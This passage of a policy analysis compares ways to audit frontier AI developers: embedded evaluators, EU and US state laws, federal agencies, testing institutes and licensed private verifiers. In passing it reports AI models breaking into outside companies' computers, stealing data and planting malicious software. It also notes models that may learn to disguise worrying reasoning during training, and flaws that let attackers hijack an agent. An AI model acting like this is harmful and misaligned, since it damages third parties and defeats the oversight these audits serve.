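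| When to assess | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms to agree | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all of these before work begins |
| What to publish | Nothing, the fact that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
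| How to escalate concerns | No formal procedure, or referral to a senior employee, an oversight body or a government body | A named senior employee first, then the board or another oversight body |

The recommended subjects all concern internal use. To check the monitoring claim, an evaluator could send test activity through the live system to see whether the monitors detect it. The evaluator could also ask engineers where they think the system is weak and compare their answers with records of past incidents. The evaluator can use each source to correct the others. For example, a company might write in a document that its monitors catch most bad behaviour, even though it had tested them only against weak attacks.

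Checking a model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended, requires tests during training. A model may show a worrying tendency halfway through training but no visible sign of it at the end, perhaps because it has learned to describe its reasoning in more innocent terms. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to judge whether the company's current alignment methods will still work on the models it expects to have in three, six and twelve months.

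They prefer continuous assessment because a fixed visit can end just as it starts to produce useful findings. The investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days on site but took six. Evaluators who stay can also check that fixes still work after the company changes its systems, and they do not have to relearn those systems for each visit. There are precedents in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff at the largest banks. The main drawback, apart from cost, is that evaluators may grow too close to the people they are assessing.

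Frequent reports would let the public follow what evaluators find. A three-month interval would also match California law, which by default requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. Under the recommendations, the developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would say whether the missing details mattered to its conclusions. The developer would then publish a response explaining which of the evaluator's recommendations it would follow, by when, and why it had rejected any others.

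Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that more developers would participate if they could withdraw and stop publication, but recommend guarantees that developers cannot block findings. This seems right, because otherwise readers could not tell whether the published assessments were typical or just the ones that developers liked.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has also endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. According to Charnock and colleagues, the conditions for independence are that evaluators:

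- keep full editorial control of their reports;
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest;
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess;
- accept no payment or other reward from those developers that depends on the outcome.

### What the chief executives promised, and what followed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", whatever other companies did. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities and considered embedded evaluators the main way to verify that companies kept any promise to do so.

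Charnock and colleagues report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no commitment. Charnock and colleagues describe only Anthropic's promise as an ongoing arrangement.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within about a month. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its explanation for giving evaluators this access closely resembles the argument of Brundage and colleagues. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not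 publish information that would help criminals or competitors, so it would show that information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions.

METR's six-member team can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive material. The article also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

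METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This bears directly on the company's capability threshold for AI that speeds up research. The report explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

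METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. This is much better than leaving evidence out without saying so. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to read it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, and nobody outside the arrangement can find out.

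The case for confidential auditing can still hold despite this difficulty, because without METR the public would have had only Anthropic's interpretation. But the difficulty suggests that one team of evaluators is not enough. If a second independent team saw the same evidence and reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe it. Brundage and colleagues require several auditors at their two highest levels.

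Anthropic's arrangement is also voluntary. Nolan (2026) calls the access permanent in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, but SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot ask its supervisors to leave. The arrangement also falls short of high assurance as Brundage and colleagues define it, because Amodei offered the evaluators permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, not the authority to examine anything in the company.

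### The cost to developers

Developers' most practical objection is that independent audits take time and money. Homewood and colleagues expect senior managers to negotiate terms, employees to sit through interviews, and lawyers to check which documents reviewers may see. Charnock and colleagues add that developers would have to vet evaluators, give them secure computers and supervise their access to sensitive systems. These jobs would often fall to the engineers and security staff who already protect the company, so an audit could delay the safety work it was meant to improve.

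Some assessments are expensive to carry out. In the OpenAI investigation, using AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries cost about $400,000.

Charnock and colleagues reply that developers already do much of this work whenever they hire someone. Standard contracts would save lawyers from drafting new ones each time, and one employee could coordinate the evaluators' requests. A developer could also reuse evidence from reports that the law already requires. Above all, they expect the costs to be much smaller than the benefit of finding serious weaknesses early. They point out that OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

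This reply is persuasive for the largest developers. Even several million dollars a year is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing, and one prevented incident could repay it. However, nobody has measured how many incidents embedded evaluators prevent, so the claim that the evaluators save money overall is a judgement. The reply is weaker for small developers because, as Homewood and colleagues note, some costs stay the same however modest the review is.

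The burden may be heavier for evaluators than for developers. Few organisations are qualified, and staff who move into one company's offices have less time to test other companies' models. Charnock and colleagues hope that demand will expand the supply of evaluators. In the meantime, a developer could save effort by accepting fewer evaluators or shorter visits, but would get a less thorough assessment.

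The burden of an audit also affects who takes part. A developer that invites auditors pays for them, gives up staff time and risks embarrassing findings, while a competitor that refuses avoids all three. Brundage and colleagues warn that the most responsible companies could be at a disadvantage while the public remained exposed to the least careful ones. Amodei drew a similar conclusion, and in September he called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. In November he made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a proposed law.

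## The case for government regulators and public testing institutes

A voluntary audit covers only developers that agree to it. A government can require the others to take part, and it has powers that no auditor can get by contract. It can demand documents, make companies report accidents, fine them, and forbid them to release or run a model. It can also test for dangers that private experts may not be allowed to know about.

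Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of the advantage governments have through their access to classified information. An evaluator needs to know weapons secrets to check whether a model reveals them, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, knows them. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the agency had helped it build a filter to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests.

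Advocacy groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen argued in a September 2026 letter to the US Senate that voluntary promises "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They wanted the government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

### Inspectors with a legal right to enter

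Anthropic can end METR's access, but a nuclear operator that shut out its inspectors would break the law. Charnock and colleagues note that on-site inspection has a legal basis in several industries. Nuclear operators must give resident inspectors free office space and the same access as regular plant employees, and they may not warn staff that an inspector has arrived. Federal examiners can question the officers of a national bank under oath, and the regulator can publish its report if the bank has not followed its recommendations after 120 days. A drug factory that refuses or delays an inspection cannot lawfully sell its products in the United States, because the law then treats them as adulterated.

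Inspectors do not always use their powers in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve reviewed its own supervision of the bank and concluded that its staff had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Many industries also manage without government inspectors. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight of them American, to see when governments do the work themselves. Public bodies tended to be more involved when:

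- an accident could do serious harm to people outside the company;
- experts were unsure how large the risk was;
- checking a company's claims was expensive;
- auditors needed to see sensitive information;
- the market had few companies, so that officials could keep up with the work.

In aviation, officials help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. Radio devices are less dangerous than aircraft and far more numerous, so private auditors examine them and the government supervises the auditors.

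Frontier AI looks more like aviation on most of these measures, but Stein and colleagues would still leave some auditing to private firms. They want public bodies or their appointed experts to run the most sensitive tests, such as those that need access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to build a weapon. Private firms could audit a developer's governance and security under public supervision. They could also run standard black-box tests, in which the tester only sends requests to a model and reads the answers.

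The comparison records who audits each industry but does not measure how well the audits work, so it cannot show that public examiners catch more problems than private ones would.

Stein and colleagues also argue that governments should start early because private companies that learn about a danger through privileged access may keep it to themselves, as oil companies did with their climate change research. In several industries, including aviation and healthcare, officials learned by seeing companies' information directly, wrote clearer standards, and over time left more of the auditing to private firms. On this view, governments should do the hardest AI tests now because nobody yet knows how to write a reliable checklist for others to follow.

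### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act gives a public authority more power over frontier developers than the state laws in California and New York do. It applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, including those of American companies. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

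These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can ask for the source code. It can then tell the developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

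The EU AI Act does not explain in detail how to test a model, so independent experts drafted a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show it in another way. Meta refused to sign when the code appeared, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. Developers can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through a full assessment. They can also skip them if they looked early on for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and did not find one, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding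 whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is reasonable if the developer compares the models honestly, although a small upgrade may add a dangerous skill that nobody thought to look for. The second is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. A developer that offers poor terms or too little time may well get no suitable applicants. The Commission would need to look at how the developer searched as well as the result.

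### California and New York

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a reduced version of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Before passing SB 53, the legislature weakened it further by removing the attorney general's power to update its definitions.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they decide what it contains. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

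New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. CalMatters (2025) reported that New York planned to rewrite much of the law to match California's wording. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for large developers.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
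| Safety framework | Signatories of the code send it to the Commission | Developer publishes it | Developer publishes it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

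A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of $300 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a single violation in California. A $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade such a company to delay a valuable model, so the state laws depend more on publicity and the threat of a lawsuit.

An early test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, came when an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI may have had no duty under the law to tell the state. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident fell below the threshold for reporting. The law's definitions help explain why. For example, it counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, later asked California to strengthen it, according to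 *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Nobody routinely checks whether developers keep the promises in their frameworks, either. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Something like this happened in September 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the missing assessments included one on loss of control. An outsider could notice that they were missing because the law had made the promise public. It would have been harder for an outsider to notice that a published assessment was wrong.

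The state can investigate when it suspects something. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that the attorney general has issued OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

In *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, studies how California is putting SB 53 into practice and defends the law as a first step. The paper argues that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but that people may come to harm if legislators wait for certainty. SB 53 addresses this problem by letting developers design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and allowing the government to check their claims. Legislators can then use the evidence to write better rules.

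Singer and colleagues identify three decisions that the law leaves open and that affect how much evidence the state gets: which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how officials should sort incident reports. A vague framework would be easy to follow but hard to enforce, and officials who received hundreds of minor reports could miss an important one. Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs better ways to evaluate AI, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will take over AI research entirely.

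California's government has since proposed going further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from a state agency, which consulted four outside experts. The agency recommends that:

- the state set minimum safety standards for all AI companies;
- developers undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment;
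- the state be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- the state be able to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

The standards and the shutdown power would address two of the main weaknesses of SB 53, but they were only recommendations in November 2026. A California law normally takes effect in the January after it passes. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that a bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of legislators support it.

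### The Federal Trade Commission and the blocked Senate bill

The United States has no federal law that requires safety tests of frontier models, but some agencies can act under older laws, such as those that let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation in the summer and sought documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026), the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company it had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

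The FTC can therefore obtain records and sworn answers that an invited evaluator could only request. However, the law it enforces is a poor fit for some of the most serious risks. It works well against a company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, but it may not help against one that honestly describes a dangerous experiment on a model it never sells.

On 29 September 2026, the day Trump signed the voluntary White House accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 by unanimous consent. The bill would have required safety reviews of AI models. Unanimous consent is quicker than a normal vote, but a single objection blocks it. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reports that Warner promised to continue but did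 not expect Congress to return until after the elections on 3 November.

Cruz's objection blocked the shortcut, but senators could still consider the bill in the usual way. They never voted on it, so the number of supporters is unknown. Opposition to the procedure did not follow simple party lines. Earlier that month, the Senate had blocked a similar request from John Kennedy, a Republican whose AI Emergency Button Act was widely known as a "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

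Other senators were negotiating a broader law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. In exchange, it would have overridden state AI laws. The groups that signed the September letter urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, report that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the elections.

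### Public testing institutes

Governments can also test models without regulating them. The UK's AISI is part of the government's science and technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Neither has a legal right to enter a developer's offices or obtain an unreleased model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. CAISI's predecessor signed its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

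The institutes give models difficult questions, run them as agents in simulated environments, and try to get past their safeguards. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview as an agent in a simulated attack on a company network. AISI also publishes Inspect, free software for running such tests, so that other evaluators do not have to build everything themselves.

Some of this work has led directly to fixes. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method for misleading the agent could take control about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. This account comes from OpenAI itself, but the company has little reason to invent flaws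 in its products.

A developer that ignored such a report would face no penalty from AISI or CAISI. The institutes can warn the company, inform the rest of the government and, if their agreements allow it, publish their findings, but they cannot stop a release. Another part of the government may be able to stop one, as the US export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed, if there is a suitable law and officials are willing to use it.

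Engineers may speak more openly to a testing institute that has no legal powers, since it cannot fine their employer. But such an institute has to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it needs access to, and a developer can withdraw its cooperation just when a test matters most. A legal right to test, like the European Commission's, would remove this weakness, and officials could still rely on voluntary cooperation for most of the daily work.

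### Expertise, speed and politics

Critics doubt that governments can hire enough people who understand the technology. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, and that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen of them. They based the total on staffing in other industries, adjusted for an American AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. Matching the oversight of medical devices would take 100 to 200 people, and matching that of nuclear cybersecurity would take 1,250 to 2,000. Stein and colleagues call these figures rough, and the AI industry has grown a great deal since 2024.

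Many of the people governments need have attractive alternatives. One person who worked on the Carnegie study has since joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the study's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

AISI's work shows that a government can recruit capable testers, at least on a modest scale. Stein and colleagues suggest paying for more testers partly through industry fees and keeping a pool of approved outside experts for busy periods. Private auditors could take the more routine work. These measures would help, but they would not solve the scientific problem. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to design tests that reliably measure what they are supposed to. If a regulator made a poor test a legal requirement, every developer would have to keep using it.

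Some critics complain that governments are too slow to regulate AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow, so regulation should start with compulsory transparency. The EU's experience supports the claim about speed. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until 2026.

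However, a law does not have to specify the tests. It can require developers to keep risks below a certain level and give officials access, and it can let officials update the technical details. It can also give them emergency powers in advance, so they don't need a new law when something goes wrong. Transparency rules, AEI's alternative, can also fall short. SB 53 was a transparency law, but it did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in. Such rules also need definitions, which can become outdated just as quickly.

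Political control is harder to deal with. A minister or president may want reassuring results about a domestic company or alarming ones about a foreign rival. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were much easier to misuse than American ones. The tests may well have been sound, but the US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, immediately used them to argue against relying on foreign AI. Governments also change their positions. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and two years later he was promoting a state power to order shutdowns.

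Legislators can protect regulators from some of this pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party, but Trump dismissed one of them in June 2025. Publishing test methods and results would let outside experts check whether politics had affected them, although the most sensitive results would have to stay secret. Having several authorities also helps. If the US government suppressed a finding about an American model, the European Commission could still investigate a version sold in Europe, and California could still demand reports. But Moses notes that a US Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws, so the state's power to demand them is in dispute.

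## The case for private auditors required or licensed by law

Governments struggle to hire enough AI experts, and a developer can dismiss an auditor it invited. Some legislators therefore favour a middle course, in which the government sets the aims and approves private auditors to check whether developers meet them.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed this idea under the name "regulatory markets". *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, explains how it works. The government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to pursue them. Developers must pay one of these regulators for oversight, and the government can hold the regulators to account. American bills generally call such bodies independent verification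 organisations, or IVOs.

For example, a government might require developers to keep the risk of their internal agents breaking into other organisations below a certain level. It would let each verifier choose how to test this. One might attack the sandboxes, and another might search the agents' logs every day. If a verifier approved a developer shortly before its agents escaped, officials could examine the verifier's work and withdraw its licence.

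The main arguments for private auditors are expertise and speed. Legislators and agencies know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and rules written in advance go out of date. Auditors could change their tests without waiting for new legislation, and competition would give them a reason to improve. If the law required audits, a developer also could not end them when the findings became unwelcome.

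The government would still need some experts of its own. A developer may prefer a lenient verifier, and officials can prevent it from choosing one only if they can tell lenient verifiers from rigorous ones. But supervising a handful of verifiers should take fewer people than testing every model.

Dean Ball, another supporter, compares the arrangement to bank supervision and calls his version "private governance". According to LawAI, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation.

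### Five designs compared

Illinois, Connecticut and California have passed laws that give private auditors a role. Legislators have also proposed stricter schemes in the federal FRONTIER Act and California's ASSURE Act.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 | California ASSURE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Bill in the US House | Law; pilot starts 1 July 2027 | Law; criteria for verifiers due by 1 January 2028 | Bill introduced on 7 December 2026 |
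| Who takes part | Large developers must | The largest developers must | Companies that volunteer | Companies that volunteer | Large developers must |
| Who chooses the auditor | Developer | Normally the developer, from licensed verifiers | Normally the company, from up to five approved verifiers | Company, from verifiers the state designates | State |
| Who pays | Developer | Normally the developer | Normally the company | Company may pay, but not according to the result | Unspecified in the official summary |
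| What the auditor checks | Compliance | Whether the developer's framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk | Compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy | Risks of AI systems, or controls needed to comply with state law | Large developers and their frontier models, from inside the company |
| Who sees the results | The law sets rules for publishing them | Federal officials | Unspecified for single companies; a research institute reports on the whole pilot | No duty to publish; the state receives yearly reports on verifiers' methods | Unspecified in the official summary |
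| What can follow | Fines for breaking the law | Emergency suspension of a dangerous model | A certificate helps a company in court | An audit counts as evidence in court | Emergency suspension of a model |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement begins a year later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

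The Illinois auditor has a fairly narrow job, similar to the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues describe, which a developer can pass by promising little. But the developer's framework must still cover certain subjects, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, third-party evaluations and the internal use of frontier models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, licensed IVOs would conduct "ongoing assessments" of the largest developers. The IVOs would judge whether a developer's framework is good enough to control catastrophic risk, so a company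 could not pass merely by following a weak framework.

PolicyRisk's *HR9925* sets the revenue threshold for "very large" developers at $5 billion, ten times the Illinois figure. A federal under secretary would license the verifiers and apply conflict-of-interest rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would monitor whether the market had enough verifiers. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that defied such an order could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million and criminal charges.

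Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for the state's pilot, according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to the audit firm BABL AI. The verifiers will check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, which deal more with everyday harms than with the catastrophic risks that concern Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors. Other states may therefore learn more from the pilot about running a verification scheme than about checking frontier models.

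Virginia is moving more cautiously. Its legislature told a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and could consider a bill early in 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The California law SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who qualifies as an IVO. The main criteria in the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), are that an IVO has enough technical expertise and does not depend on the company it assesses for its management or operations. The agency must also work out how to suspend or remove IVOs for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

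No company has to hire one of these verifiers. Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. It is therefore odd that McNerney, who wrote the law, told an audience that companies were now "on notice" that evaluators would examine them, as Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from selling audits, but it doesn't require anyone to buy one.

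Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would require developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research to accept embedded evaluators, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). The state would assign the evaluators so that developers could not pick friendly ones. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them.

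Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that California's emergency services office could suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator inside a company could then take an urgent warning to that office if the company ignored it. On the same day, Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing power between safety, research and customers. Independent verifiers would have to confirm the figures.

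The bill has powerful backers, including the state's attorney general. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly supports AB 1 in *RTFB*, a commentary on both bills, but expects the sponsors to fix some technical problems. The commentary also lists individual employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who have welcomed AB 1. The legislature had only just received the bill, so its terms may change.

If the bill does not pass, the first compulsory audits will be in Illinois in 2028. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a sponsor of both California bills, told followers that AI systems might begin fully improving themselves in 2027. If they do, the Illinois audits would come after the development that supporters of compulsory audits most want checked.

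### What a certificate should be worth in court

A voluntary scheme has to offer companies something in return for the cost and the risk of embarrassment. The first version of SB 813 offered protection from lawsuits.

That version would have let the attorney general appoint private bodies for renewable three-year terms to write safety standards and certify AI models (BillTrack50, *CA SB813*, 2025). Certification would have created a legal presumption that could protect the developer in lawsuits over the model (LegiPlex, *California Senate Bill SB813*, 2026).

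Suppose a certified model breaks into a hospital's computers and the hospital sues the developer. Ordinarily, the hospital would have to show that the developer did not take reasonable care. A presumption in the developer's favour would make this harder, because the court would start by assuming that the developer took care. Complete immunity would end the case however careless the developer had been. LawAI reports that under Connecticut's weaker approach, certification would help a company defend itself without fully shielding it from liability.

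California eventually dropped the shield. By January 2026, SB 813 proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists Fathom as the bill's source. In a later version, described in the California Assembly's *SB 813*, the commission would have written a minimum standard and a more advanced one. The commission was later dropped too. LawAI counts the bill as a failure, but Newsom signed what remained of it on 9 September 2026.

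Under the final law, a company's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A court can consider the audit alongside the other evidence, and the hospital can argue that the auditor missed something obvious. Failing to meet one of the new standards also does not by itself make a company liable.

The argument for a stronger liability shield is that it would bring more developers under outside scrutiny, and that a company that has met a demanding standard deserves some legal certainty. But victims would bear the losses from a verifier's mistakes. A certified developer would also have less reason to exceed the standard, even if its engineers knew of a danger that the standard didn't cover.

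These problems are worse when the developer hires the verifier, because a company could choose one likely to give it both a favourable report and legal protection. California's final wording seems safer for that reason, but it gives companies little incentive to volunteer for verification. Illinois avoids this dilemma by requiring audits.

### Why supporters want a licensed market

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public currently learns about dangerous failures only if a company chooses to disclose them. They cite OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case at Anthropic. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor's mistake had given the models internet access during a test. The models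 took data from one of the companies and left malicious software at another.

Anthropic did not notice the break-ins when they happened, which is good evidence that a developer's own monitoring can miss serious incidents, but weaker evidence for any particular audit law. An auditor who checked once a year that the company had a monitoring policy would probably have missed them too, while one who regularly searched the logs might have found them. The benefit therefore depends on how closely the law requires auditors to look.

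Freedman and Hadfield also compare AI with aircraft, medicines and company accounts, where the company does not make the final judgment. Only company accounts are a clear precedent for their proposal. Government agencies decide whether an airliner may carry passengers or a medicine may go on sale, so those two examples support public regulators at least as well as licensed private ones.

Freedman and Hadfield's more distinctive argument is that the law could increase the supply of verifiers by guaranteeing demand for verification. Most experts on frontier AI safety now work for the developers. With guaranteed demand, specialists could build careers outside those companies, and security companies, accounting firms, and groups such as METR and Apollo Research could expand. Freedman and Hadfield also think insurers would find AI easier to cover if they had assessments from someone they trusted.

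CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement in September 2026. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal law requiring outsiders to assess developers' work. This support makes it harder for opponents to call mandatory audits unworkable. However, OpenAI supported only parts of the bill, and a single federal system could spare it from having to satisfy several states' rules.

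### Choosing and paying the verifier

LawAI objects to the market for verifiers because, in most of these schemes, the developer selects and pays the organisation that certifies it. A verifier that sets high standards therefore risks losing customers to one that does not. Competition could make the tests easier to pass, rather than improve them as supporters expect.

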